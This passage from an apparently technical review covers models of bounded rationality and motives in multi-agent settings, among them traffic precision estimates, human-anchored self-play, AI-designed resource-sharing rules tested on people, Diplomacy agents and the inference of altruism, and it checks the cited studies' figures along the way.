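In traffic, the rule requires Q, the value of each action in each situation, including everything the driver can expect afterwards. Fitting β would be easy if Q were known, but Q depends on β. For example, the value of pulling into a gap depends on whether the driver behind will brake, which depends on β, the driver's precision.

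The two-person helping game shows the problem on a small scale. The advantage of helping in that game was 4.5q − 1, where q is the chance that the partner helps. Suppose 90 per cent of people help. A modeller who assumes that partners always help calculates an advantage of 3.5, which gives β = ln(0.9/0.1)/3.5, or about 0.63. But a population with β = 0.63 would settle at a helping rate of about 86 per cent, below the observed 90 per cent. If the modeller instead assumes that partners help 90 per cent of the time, the advantage is 3.05 and β is about 0.72, which reproduces the observed rate.

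In this game the modeller can read q directly from the data. In traffic, almost every situation is slightly different from all the others, and Q depends on a long sequence of later choices by several drivers. Pham and colleagues therefore solve the game again for each candidate:

1. They try β at 1, 2, 5, 8, 10, 15 and 20. For each value, they train the simulated drivers for 50,000 iterations, so that policies and values settle together.
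2. They calculate how probable the resulting policies make the actions in 10,000 recorded human trajectories.
3. Starting from the best candidate, they adjust β in the direction that improves the fit, retraining the drivers for 5,000 iterations each time. The slope has two parts, dL/dβ = ∂L/∂β + (∂L/∂Q)(dQ/dβ), where L is the misfit. The first part is the direct effect of β on choices. The second is its effect through the changed values, which they estimate by shifting β slightly and solving again.

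This took about 66 hours of computing on graphics processors for one parameter. Wang and colleagues avoid the repeated training by having their agents learn in advance to respond to every setting of the other agent, which makes the learning problem harder.

On the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of traffic recordings made by self-driving cars, the average estimate of precision was 7.2, with a standard deviation of 2.8 across scenarios. The average was about 9.1 for highway merging and about 5.4 for unprotected left turns, where the driver crosses oncoming traffic without a signal to stop it. Using a separate value for each scenario improved the fit by 6 per cent over a fixed value of 10. A comparison with a fixed value of 7.2 would have shown more clearly how much of the improvement came from letting precision vary.

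Pham and colleagues also applied the Waymo estimate of 7.2 to nuPlan, a set of recordings from four cities, where the fit was 8 per cent worse. Re-estimating β on nuPlan gave 6.8. The average therefore differed much less between datasets than between manoeuvres, perhaps because both datasets contain a similar mix of manoeuvres. Predictions based on 7.2 could still be very inaccurate at a junction where many drivers turn left.

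The overall fit also says little about β:

| β | Misfit (bits per action) | Scenarios with a possible collision less than 3 seconds away |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.96 | 34.2% |
| 5 | 2.85 | 21.6% |
| 10 | 2.81 | 14.7% |
| 15 | 2.88 | 8.1% |

Between β = 5 and β = 15, the misfit varies by only 0.07 bits, but near misses fall by more than half. A safety engineer would care far more about near misses, so it would make sense to fit β to the human rate of them too.

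Some details of *EvoQRE* warrant caution. Its reference list credits SMART, a widely used traffic model, to the wrong people. Its printed formula for updating policies also lacks a term favouring random choice, which a softmax policy needs, although Pham and colleagues report that the trained policies were close to softmax.

### Are left turns harder, or is the reward wrong?

The precision β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the choices unchanged. Pham and colleagues don't state the reward they used, so their β of 7.2 can't be compared with one from another study. The difference in β between merging and turning left is more informative, but only if the same reward describes what drivers want in both.

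It may well reflect real difficulty. A driver turning left has to judge the speed of cars that may be far away, and at that distance small visual errors become large errors in position. On this view, β summarises other limits and changes with the situation even when the driver's eyesight stays the same. A modeller would then do better to carry the visual noise over to the new task and let that task determine how precise people appear to be.

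Leaving a motive out of the model could produce the same numbers. Suppose the model values going now 0.3 above waiting, but drivers also dislike crossing in front of oncoming cars, which reduces that advantage by 0.12, to 0.18. Drivers with a precision (β) of 9.1 would then go 84 per cent of the time. A modeller who left out the dislike would need a β of about 5.5 to explain this, and the drivers' caution would look like carelessness.

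The two explanations differ in the direction of the errors. Low precision moves the probability of every choice towards 50 per cent. An unmodelled dislike of going makes drivers wait more often in every case, including those where waiting is already the better option in the model. If waiting is better by 0.3 in the model, drivers with the hidden dislike will wait about 98 per cent of the time, and drivers whose precision is 5.5 will wait about 84 per cent of the time. Sorting the recorded left turns by which option is better in the model would therefore help to separate the explanations without new data.

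### Levels of reasoning and attitudes to risk

The calculation is no longer circular if drivers don't fully anticipate one another. In level-k models, a level-0 player does no strategic reasoning, a level-1 player responds as if the other player were level 0, and a level-2 player responds as if the other player were level 1. The values at each level depend only on the level below, so the modeller can calculate them in order, starting from level 0.

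*Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) combines this with cumulative prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. With the paper's setting, a player treats a 10 per cent chance as roughly 20 per cent and a 90 per cent chance as roughly 59 per cent. In the test, two simulated people leave a room by different doors. Level-0 players give way, so two level-1 players each expect the other to yield, and they often collide. Distorted probabilities make them more careful, because they underestimate how likely the other is to yield. Level-2 players expect an aggressive opponent and start out cautious, but distorted probabilities make them bolder, because they overestimate the small chance that the opponent will yield.

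A careful player may therefore be a level-1 player with distorted probabilities or a level-2 player without them. Tian and colleagues tested whether their method could recover the rewards, the probability distortion and the levels together by fitting it to 100 simulated interactions with precision fixed at 1. The estimated rewards had a correlation of 0.88 with the true ones, against 0.54 for a simpler method that left out both distortion and levels. Their method identified the two players' levels correctly in 86 and 92 per cent of cases. The simulated players had both features, so the simpler method was bound to do worse. All rewards were positive, so the test did not cover prospect theory's best-known claim, that losses weigh more than equal gains.

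The human evidence comes from a version of the model without risk attitudes. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) fitted rewards to 30 recorded merges and tested them on another 15. The fitted model correctly predicted 93 per cent of the decisions to yield or not, compared with 73 per cent for a model in which everyone reasons one step ahead and 60 per cent for one that assigned leader and follower roles in advance. With only 15 test merges, the gap between the first two is about three merges. The estimated rewards look plausible, since drivers already in the lane cared mostly about progress and comfort, while drivers trying to merge also cared about safety.

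### Self-play kept close to human driving

Another approach is self-play, in which copies of one agent learn by driving among themselves, without any estimate of human limits. If they are rewarded only for arriving safely, they may develop habits that work between copies but not with people, such as driving closer together than human reaction times allow.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, first trained a clone, τ, on 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained agents to reach their destinations, with a small penalty proportional to D(τ‖π), the KL divergence between the clone and the agent's policy, π. The clone serves the same purpose as the habit in Evans and Ganesh's model, but it is learned from data. This penalty discourages agents from neglecting things that people often do, whereas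 Evans and Ganesh penalized agents for doing things that are rare under the habit.

The researchers trained on 200 traffic scenes and tested on 10,000 new ones, placing a single simulated car among replayed human drivers. Plain self-play agents collided with another car 27 per cent of the time, and anchored agents did so 15 per cent of the time. The clone collided about as often as the anchored agents but reached its destination 44 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the anchored agents.

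Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated this with about 60 years of simulated driving. With 30 minutes of human data, the agents' at-fault collision rate fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent. SMART, which learns by imitation, had a rate of 1.6 per cent after training on 52 days of recordings. But SMART's movements were more realistic, scoring 0.755 on a standard measure, against 0.725 for the anchored agents and 0.680 for plain self-play. Anchoring the agents to more than 30 minutes of human data didn't raise their realism score.

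Testing an agent among replayed drivers is imperfect because they can't react to it. If the simulated car stops where the original driver kept going, a recorded car may hit it from behind, so Cornelisse and colleagues count at-fault collisions separately. The test also can't show whether a human driver would have braked, hesitated or taken advantage of a cautious agent.

The anchor doesn't separate drivers' motives from their limits. Cornelisse and Vinitsky acknowledge that their reward leaves out much of what drivers care about, that they rely on the clone to supply the rest, and that it isn't clear whether the penalty can do so. For example, plain self-play agents rush because discounting makes arriving early more rewarding. In the larger study, anchored agents took 64 steps per scene on average, compared with 38 for plain self-play. The human data corrected the pace, but this doesn't show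 whether people drive slowly because they prefer to or because they have to.

### What each method predicts best

These researchers used different roads and different measures, so their scores can't be ranked directly. Wang and colleagues' agents are best at reproducing physical movements in an encounter, such as how a pedestrian slows before the kerb and how a driver brakes. They are weakest at predicting who gives way, which the level-k model of merging does well. Adding levels of reasoning to agents with realistic limits on sight and movement therefore looks worth trying.

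EvoQRE is designed to reproduce the spread of human movements. Its misfit is 2.83 bits per action, far below the 3.44 of a model that assumes drivers are perfectly rational, but only slightly below the 2.87 of VBD. VBD is a generative model that learns from recorded traffic without estimating anyone's precision. Anchored self-play is best at getting through traffic without causing a crash, and large-scale imitation still produces the most lifelike movement.

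The ranking could change on a road with new rules. If a city replaced a zebra crossing with one where cars have priority, the penalty for departing from the clone would pull anchored agents towards the old habit of stopping. Wang and colleagues could remove the 30-point penalty for not giving way and retrain their agents with the same visual noise, because people's eyesight would not have changed. Their method is therefore more likely to predict behaviour at the new crossing correctly, if the hand-set rewards are roughly right.

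## Resource sharing with simulated players copied from people

Simulated players copied from people predict behaviour under a new rule much better when those people have already played under many different rules. The best evidence for this comes from a resource-sharing game. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) copied people's choices in the game without estimating any motives or limits. They then used reinforcement learning to train a planner, a separate network that decides how much of the resource each simulated player receives. Finally, they recruited new groups of people to play under the planner.

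### A field of 200 flowers

Four players share a field that starts with 200 flowers. In each of 40 rounds, a manager hands out flowers from the field, and each player chooses how many to keep as earnings and how many to give back. Every flower a player gives back adds 1.4 flowers to the field, but the field can't hold more than 200 and never recovers once it is empty. The field stays full if everyone gives back 1/1.4 of what they receive, or about 71 per cent. A player who keeps more than the other 29 per cent may earn more than the others, but if they all do it, the field shrinks.

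The researchers wrote a family of rules for the manager. With R flowers in the field, player i receives

e_i = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × c_i/Σc,

where c_i is what that player gave back in the previous round, Σc is the total that all four gave back, and w sets the mixture. At w = 1 everyone gets an equal share, and at w = 0 the shares are proportional to what each player gave back.

Both extremes, the equal rule and the proportional rule, have a weakness. A preprint of the study, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, shows a round in which four players received 50 flowers each and gave back 14, 0, 0 and 28. The returned flowers grew to 42 × 1.4 = 58.8 in the field. Under the equal rule, each player would get 14.7 next, so the player who gave back 28 would receive no more than the two who gave back nothing. Under the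 proportional rule, the four would get 19.6, 0, 0 and 39.2. The two players with no flowers would have nothing to give back, so they could never receive any again.

### From human games to a trained planner

The first clones were trained on 537 games. In 303 of them the manager followed hand-written rules, mostly with w varying from game to game, and in the other 234 it was a prototype planner. Each clone is a network with memory that predicts what fraction of an offer one player will give back, given the four players' current offers, what each gave back in the previous round and the size of the field. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made more probable.

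The clone doesn't receive w as an input. It responds to offers and to the history of the game, so a new rule causes trouble only if it leads to situations unlike those in the training data. Because those data include people's behaviour under many rules, the clone is partly protected from the Lucas argument against relying on fitted regularities. But if the manager announced that anyone who gave back less than half would be shut out for good, people could change their behaviour at once, while the clone would behave as before until the offers changed.

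The planner's reward was the total number of flowers that the four players kept over 40 rounds. The planner could give different amounts to different players, hold some flowers back and use its memory of earlier rounds. Only the planner learned at this stage. The simulated players could react to what happened within a game, but unlike the agents in Clean Up or at the zebra crossing, they couldn't learn better ways to play against the planner.

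### What happened with new people

In the first main experiment, 640 new participants played in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each of four managers. The Gini coefficient in the table measures inequality in total earnings. It is 0 if everyone earns the same, and 0.75 if one of four players earns everything.

| Manager | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active | Gini coefficient |
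|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (w = 1) | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Half and half (w = 0.5) | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional shares (w = 0) | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Trained planner | 65% | 55% | just over 0.2 |

The 55 per cent is slightly uncertain. The paper's wording makes it a share of the 26 games that lasted, but 55 per cent of 26 isn't a whole number. The researchers probably meant 22 of all 40 games, which is exactly 55 per cent.

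Groups under the planner earned about 150 per cent more (p = 0.001) than groups under the proportional rule, the best of the three hand-written rules. Their earnings were also more equal. Inequality was even lower under the first two rules, because most of those fields collapsed early and nobody earned much. The planner did better than the proportional rule because it kept more people in the game. It didn't make the field last significantly longer.

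Koster and colleagues then examined how the planner did this and found that it often cut off players who had given back too little, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then readmitted them with a larger offer. It also shared more equally when the field was fuller. To check that the fullness of the field caused this, they gave the planner false figures for it in simulation. When the figure was a tenth of the true one, the planner divided the flowers much as the proportional rule does, and when the figure was inflated, its offers became more equal.

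This suggested a rule simple enough to explain to players, in which w depends on the size of the field:

w = (R/200)^k.

The researchers tried a range of exponents on the clones and kept k = 22, which earned the most and makes the rule very steep. A full field gives w = 1, so everyone gets 50 flowers. At 190 flowers, w is about 0.32, and a player who gave back nothing gets about 15 flowers. That player gets about 4 when the field is at 180, and almost none at 150. In effect, the people who give back most rebuild the field, and the manager readmits the others only when there are enough flowers for them to take a useful part.

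A second experiment tested this simple rule on people, with 40 new groups playing under it, 40 under the planner and 40 under the proportional rule. Groups earned more under the simple rule and the planner than under the proportional rule, with no significant difference between the first two. Inequality was lowest under the simple rule. Simulations with the clones had predicted that the simple rule would do about as well as the planner, although the clones were not trained on any data from the simple rule.

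### Closing the loop without inferring a motive

The researchers then added 453 games played by people to the original data, for a total of 990, and trained eight larger clones and a second planner. In a third experiment, they compared this planner with the simple rule, using 80 new groups for each. The second planner produced higher earnings (p < 0.05), and the simple rule again produced less inequality.

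The study recorded behaviour, built simulated people, predicted what would happen under a new rule, tested the prediction on new participants, revised the simulated people and ran a fresh test. None of the Clean Up, market or traffic studies completed as many of these steps. However, the study didn't estimate people's motives and limits, and its simulated players don't learn. It can therefore predict that people give more after a short exclusion, but it can't explain why. They may want to avoid losing more money, or they may feel that they have been caught being selfish. The planner works without this explanation, but someone who wanted to use temporary exclusion in a real fishery would probably need it.

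The evidence that the second pass through the loop improved the planner is weaker. The first planner earned about as much as the simple rule and the second earned more, but the third experiment, which tested the second planner, also had twice as many groups per manager. The second planner's lead over the simple rule had a z-score of 2.35. With half as many groups, the same lead would have given about 1.7, which is not significant. Comparing the two planners directly with the same participants would settle this.

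In a questionnaire, participants clearly preferred the simple rule. They rated it as fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again. The instructions may partly explain this preference, because they described how the simple rule worked but gave only the planner's goal, which was to make everyone as much money as possible.

A fourth experiment had 80 groups play three games in a row, half under the second planner and half under the proportional rule. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the planner and fell under the proportional rule. This result favours the planner, but it also means that people's behaviour was still changing after a whole game. Clones trained only on people playing a single game have no data on the second and third games, and nothing in their design would make them improve with practice as people do.

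### Where the method came from

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method in a study of voting. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. Players could put coins into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a manager shared it out. Each group played ten rounds under one sharing rule and ten under another, then voted on which to use in a final bonus game. The planner's goal was to win votes.

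The researchers used clones to copy people's contributions, but they modelled the vote with the softmax rule (β = 1.4). They scored each sharing rule by the total a player had received from the fund relative to that player's allotment of coins, because this had best predicted votes in pilot games. So the study that introduced the "copying" method did include a small model of what people want. The 2025 study didn't need one because its planner maximised earnings, which the game records directly. The questionnaire shows, though, that people don't always prefer the manager that earns them the most.

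The planner learned to pay people mainly according to the share of their own allotment they contributed, and to pay almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. It won 66 per cent of votes against equal division and 61 per cent against payment in proportion to coins contributed. It won 54.5 per cent overall against a similar rule, payment in proportion to the share of allotment contributed, but 47 per cent when the starting amounts were most unequal.

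One experiment in the 2022 study offers evidence on whether copying people produces a better planner. The researchers trained a second planner in the same way, but with simulated players that learned to maximise their own returns instead of clones. Of 736 new participants, 57 per cent preferred the planner trained on clones. The other planner had learned to favour the three poorer players in each group of four, but the real rich players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less to share. When all four players started with the same amount, the two planners did equally well.

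This shows that human data can improve a planner, but not that copying people is better than estimating their motives. The rival players were purely selfish and had no fitted limits, like the perfectly rational baselines in the market studies. Agents whose concern for fairness was estimated from the same pilot games would have been much stronger rivals.

### When the simulated players are wrong

A planner trained in simulation searches a huge number of possible rules for one that earns a high score. A rule can score well because it works on people, or because the clones respond to it better than people would. Suppose 100 different rules would each earn a human group 1,000 points, and the simulation's estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 100. The best-looking rule will appear to earn about 1,250, although it is no better than the rest. Searching more rules increases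 this overestimate. Including unusual rules also increases it, because the clones have few human examples to copy for those rules and their errors are likely to be larger.

Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) describe the problem as a paradox in *Deep mechanism design*, a review of this line of work. Researchers need a good model of people to find a good rule, but they can't build that model until people have played under the good rule. Tacchetti and colleagues also warn that imitation can fail when a whole group moves from one stable pattern to another. For example, telephone adoption jumps once enough people have a telephone, and records from before the jump may give little sign of it.

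In practice, the solution is to keep collecting data, and *HCMD-zero* (2022) automates this for the voting game. It starts with a random sharing rule and records people playing and voting. It then trains clones on all the data so far, improves the rule against the clones and recruits more people to play under the improved rule. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, it took about seven cycles to produce a rule that was more popular than strong rules designed by researchers.

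In the flower game, several other features reduced the risk. The original data covered many values of w as well as the prototype planners, so the clones' training data included some of the odd offers that a trained network makes. The first planner trained with four different clones, so it gained less from exploiting a mistake that only one of them made. The simple rule has only one adjustable number, which leaves the search little room to exploit the clones' mistakes. However, the researchers chose the final version of each planner by how much it earned with the clones it had trained on. Using clones copied from different people would have been a fairer test.

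The simulated and human results agreed well. In the first experiment, Koster and colleagues compared the distributions of total earnings, inequality, the number of active players and the round in which the field ran out. The human games fell largely within the range of the simulated ones for all four managers. This agreement is weaker evidence for the three hand-written rules, because the clones had learned from similar games. The simple rule in the second experiment is a better test because it was new to the clones. Its participants had also read an explanation of the rule, unlike the people in the clones' training data.

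But the researchers already knew from exploratory games that the first planner worked well with people. The main experiment confirmed this with new participants, so there is little doubt about that planner. The experiment is weaker evidence about how often planners that succeed in simulation fail with people, because a planner that failed in the exploratory games might never have reached the main experiment.

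Some of the simulated results also go well beyond the human data. The clones predicted that games would last an average of 271 rounds under the first planner, 105 under the proportional rule and 32 under the equal rule, but the main experiments stopped at 40 rounds. The preprint also reports that the planner kept working in simulation when the field was larger or flowers grew back faster. No people had played these changed games, so this result depends, as the preprint acknowledges, on whether the clones would still behave like people in them.

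### Optimising while staying close to human play

The anchored self-play that Cornelisse and colleagues used for driving falls between copying people and letting agents optimise freely. The method comes from research on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players all move at once and usually need help from rivals to make progress. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

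Agents trained only by self-play do badly with people in such a game, because they are unlikely to settle on the conventions that people use to cooperate. Clones follow the conventions but play much worse than the experts they copy, probably because they don't plan ahead.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) combined the two in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. Their agent maximises its expected score minus the Kullback-Leibler cost that Evans and Ganesh used, again scaled by λ. A clone of human play, which they call the anchor, replaces the habit.

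Suppose the clone plays move A 80 per cent of the time and move B 20 per cent, but B is worth 0.1 more. With λ = 1, the agent still plays A 78 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.1 it plays A about 60 per cent of the time, and with λ = 0.01 it almost always plays B.

In chess and Go, where players take turns, Jacob and colleagues got a similar effect from a standard search method that starts from the clone's suggestions. The table gives the share of human moves that each version predicted correctly, with the best search setting for each group of players.

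| Players | Clone alone | Clone with search |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

The gains are small, but in chess they grow with the players' skill, as one would expect if stronger players plan further ahead. Search had a much larger effect on playing strength. Agents that used it won more than 85 per cent of their games against the clones in both chess and Go.

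In Diplomacy, the anchored agent with λ = 0.1 predicted human moves about as accurately as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much when playing against six copies of it. With a much weaker anchor, λ = 0.001, the agent predicted human moves better than a search with no anchor and scored slightly more. Two agents trained by self-play predicted only 29 and 38 per cent of people's orders, even though the second had started from human data.

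Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, extended the method from choosing moves to training. Their agent, Diplodocus, models the other players as having different values of λ, with some staying close to the clone and others playing more for the score. Diplodocus itself uses a low λ. They tested two versions in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew an agent was playing but not which player it was.

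The tournament also included an agent that had learned the best response to clones, much as the planners in the flower game did, so it is a useful test of how much an agent loses by training against imperfect copies of people. An average player would score about 14 per cent. The mixed opponents in the table are other agents, including clones and agents trained by self-play.

| Agent | Score against people | Rank among 43 regular players | Score against mixed opponents |
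|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, stronger anchor | 27% | 1 | 28% |
| Diplodocus, weaker anchor | 26% | 3 | 29% |
| Best response to clones | 23% | 6 | 18% |
| Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 | 13% |

Bakhtin and colleagues think the best-response agent did worse partly because it overfitted to the clone, and partly because real people make fewer terrible moves than the clone does. But against people, the gap between this agent and Diplodocus is small compared with the uncertainty of about 4 percentage points in each score. Training against clones produced a strong player here, with at most a moderate loss from the clones' errors. The gap in the last column is clearer, but it comes from games against other agents, so it doesn't show how much those errors matter against people.

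Anchoring could also help in the flower game. Simulated players could start as clones and then learn to earn a little more under each new planner, with a penalty for straying from what people did. They would then learn somewhat from experience, as the people did over three games. This might also expose planners that work only if players never learn to exploit them.

But the modeller would then have to decide what the simulated players are trying to gain. In Diplomacy, the score is a reasonable choice. In the flower game, someone who gives back 80 per cent of their flowers may be protecting their own future income or may care about the other three players. People with these different motives would learn different things from the same planner.

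## Separating self-interest from concern for others

The helping experiment, in which 62 per cent of people pay 1 to give a partner 3, shows why motives are hard to identify. Any combination of weight on the partner's gain (α) and precision (β) fits this figure equally well if β(3α − 1) is about 0.49, and so do other motives. For example, the last row of the table describes people who don't care about the partner but get enjoyment worth 1.5 from the act of helping.

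| Explanation | Gift 3, cost 1 | Gift 2, cost 1 | Gift 3, cost 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5, β = 1 | 62% | 50% | 38% |
| α = 0.67, β = 0.5 | 62% | 54% | 50% |
| α = 0.37, β = 5 | 62% | 21% | 1% |
| α = 0, enjoys helping, β = 1 | 62% | 62% | 38% |

A second game can separate the first three rows. Let L₃ and L₂ be the log-odds of helping, ln(P/(1 − P)), with gifts of 3 and 2. If nobody enjoys helping for its own sake, then L₃ = β(3α − 1) and L₂ = β(2α − 1), which gives

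β = 2L₃ − 3L₂ and α = (L₃ − L₂)/β.

If 54 per cent of people help when the gift is 2, the estimates are about 0.5 for β and about 0.66 for α. If only 21 per cent help, β is about 5 and α about 0.37. But with 100 people in each game and a true β of 1, the standard error of β is about 0.7, so the experiment couldn't rule out 0.5.

If enjoyment is also possible, and g stands for it, the log-odds are β(α × gift + g − cost). Changing the gift then reveals the product βα, but not β or α alone, however many sizes the researchers try. Raising the cost from 1 to 2 does reveal β, because it lowers the log-odds by exactly that amount. This also gives a more precise estimate, with a standard error of about 0.3 for the same number of people. Varied environments therefore help only if they vary something that separates the parameters. All of this assumes that people are alike and that β stays the same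 when the payoffs change, which the studies cited by Haile and colleagues give some reason to doubt.

### Why changing partners helps

In the helping game, the experimenter knows what each outcome is worth in money. In a shared kitchen, nobody outside knows what each cook enjoys, so a modeller has to infer private rewards and concern for others together. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, work out when this is possible. Researchers chose the social rewards in Clean Up by hand, but this method estimates them from behaviour. In a group of n players, player i's total reward is

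R_i = r_i + (λ_i/(n − 1)) Σ r_k.

The private reward r_i depends on the situation and on player i's own action, and the sum runs over the other players. The altruism level λ_i is the weight on the others' average private reward, so with two players it plays the same role as α. A player with λ = 0 is selfish, one with λ = 1 counts the others' average reward as much as their own, and one with λ = −1 dislikes the others' gains as much as they like their own.

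Suppose Ana keeps passing onions to Ben, who loves cooking. She may enjoy passing onions, or she may want Ben to do well. If she then works with Carla, who has no interest in cooking, and passes onions just as often, she probably enjoys the task itself. If she stops, she probably did it for Ben.

Changing partners also removes an ambiguity that exists even for a person acting alone. A modeller can add a bonus for entering a situation and a matching penalty for leaving it, known as potential shaping, without changing the person's best behaviour. The modeller therefore can't infer the rewards exactly from behaviour in one environment. In a group, the situation that follows an action depends on what the other players do, so a bonus and penalty that cancel out with one set of partners will generally not cancel out with another.

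Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that one extra player can be enough to separate self-interest from concern for others. In a two-player game, three people can form three pairs, so each person plays with two partners. If the partners behave differently enough, the observations determine every altruism level exactly, and every private reward up to a constant. But the proof assumes that the modeller knows β and everyone's policies perfectly, and that the players are in a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). Villin and Dimitrakakis also acknowledge that checking whether the partners differ enough is hard in practice.

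They state that each set of rewards has only one QRE, which isn't true in general. When both players in the helping game decide at once, with α = 0.5 and β = 5, helping rates of about 1 per cent and nearly 100 per cent are both equilibria. The proof probably still holds, because it starts from the policies that the players actually follow. But a modeller who used the inferred rewards to predict a new group's behaviour would need to know which equilibrium the group would reach.

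### Policies first, motives second

The most direct way to fit this model is to propose a set of private rewards and altruism levels, solve for the QRE, and calculate how probable it makes the recorded actions. As in the traffic study that estimated a single β, solving the game again for every candidate is slow. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore propose a Bayesian method with two stages:

1. For each group, they work out which policies could plausibly have produced the recorded actions, and draw a sample of them. This stage involves no theory of motives.
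2. They score each candidate set of motives by how sensible the sampled policies would be for players who had those motives. For each player, they calculate what the softmax rule would recommend, given what the others do, and measure its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the sampled policy in every situation. They add up the divergences for each player and take the largest total, Δ. The candidate's weight is then its prior probability multiplied by e^(−cΔ), where c sets how strictly the method penalises departures from the rule.

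They average the weights over the sampled policies and over plausible values of β, then multiply the results across groups. A candidate that explains Ana's behaviour with Ben but not with Carla therefore gets a low score. The method allows players to depart from the softmax rule but still uses the rule as the standard of good play. Villin and Dimitrakakis say it is unclear whether their measure captures the ways people are irrational.

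All the test data came from simulated agents, not people. In one test, the researchers generated random three-player games with 512 situations and gave each of four agents an altruism level between −5 and 5. In the other, inspired by the cooking game Overcooked, two of three chefs worked each shift. One chef valued delivering meals, one valued cooking, and one valued both. All three had altruism levels between −0.25 and 0, so they were selfish or slightly spiteful.

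The table gives the squared error in the estimated altruism levels, scaled so that random guessing scores 1. Each method received the same total amount of data within each test. MAMQL is an existing method that the researchers adapted to the altruism model, but not to data from several groups.

| Method | Random games | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, several groups | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Two-stage, one group | 0.352 | 0.076 |
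| Direct, several groups | 0.040 | – |
| Direct, one group | 0.059 | – |
| MAMQL, one group | 0.855 | 0.080 |

Changing partners clearly helped the two-stage method. It helped the direct method much less, perhaps because that method's main assumption, that agents play a QRE, was exactly true of the simulated agents. The direct method was less reliable in games with four players.

The errors are larger than they look. If random guessing means choosing evenly between −5 and 5, an error of 0.024 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.6 on the altruism scale. This is accurate enough to distinguish a generous player from a hostile one, but probably not to distinguish the first three values of α in the helping example, which are all within 0.3 of one another. In the kitchen, a typical miss was at least 0.26, slightly more than the whole range of true levels. The estimates showed that the chefs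 were roughly selfish, but probably not which of them was more spiteful. The estimates of their private rewards were better, with an error of 0.016 for several groups and 0.225 for one.

Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one chef with an artificial partner that used the inferred rewards and an altruism level they set between −8 and 8. With the two-stage method and several groups, the remaining chef's results were close to those with a partner that used the true rewards. With MAMQL, making the partner more altruistic didn't help the chef and sometimes did harm, because the rewards inferred for the chef were wrong.

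Applying the method to people would require checking two of its assumptions. The first is that players know what the others enjoy, which is plausible for old colleagues but not for strangers in a laboratory. The second is that a person is equally altruistic towards everyone. Many people help those who have helped them, and the modeller could mistake this reciprocity for a private taste. Paying people known amounts for their own tasks, and telling everyone the amounts, would remove much of the difficulty, because the private rewards would then be largely known and the modeller would mainly have to estimate altruism and precision.

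### Goals and the ways of pursuing them

Even with known payments, the modeller has to assume that people tend to choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens without this assumption. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and so contains all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects the two. Some of the resulting explanations are absurd but fit perfectly:

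- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the same behaviour whatever the rewards are.
- The person gets a reward for doing exactly what they do in each situation, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants the opposite of what they appear to want, and is just as reliable at choosing badly.

The softmax rule also allows this kind of reversal. It depends only on the product βΔu, so changing the sign of both β and Δu leaves every prediction the same. No new payoffs could determine which signs are correct, although they could distinguish α = 0.5 from α = 0.37.

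Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simpler of two theories that fit equally well, as scientists often do, doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards. Any such program must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and the first two absurd explanations need almost nothing more. A sensible explanation is probably longer than those two because it must also specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate or wine. The reversed explanation is about as long as the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about the absurd explanations, assuming a reasonable programming language. They give arguments that the sensible explanation is longer than the first two, but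 leave this as a conjecture.

The result is a smaller problem for predicting behaviour than for deciding what is good for people. Someone whose wants and planner are both reversed behaves the same in every game as someone with neither reversed, so a modeller who only wants predictions doesn't need to tell them apart. But if the modeller infers the reversed wants, a planner trained to satisfy them would give people exactly what they dislike. The explanation that a person is rewarded for whatever they do is equivalent to a behavioural clone. It doesn't predict what the person will do in situations where nobody has seen them act, so a test in a new task can expose it.

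People judge one another's motives all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions in their own reply to the problem. One is that β is positive, and researchers can test it indirectly by paying people to press one of two buttons. If nearly everyone presses that button, β is positive for anyone who prefers more money to less. The test therefore needs a further assumption, that people do prefer more money, but few people would dispute it. Researchers can also measure some of the planner's limits with an eye test or a memory test, without using the choices that they want to explain.

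### When the choice rule is wrong

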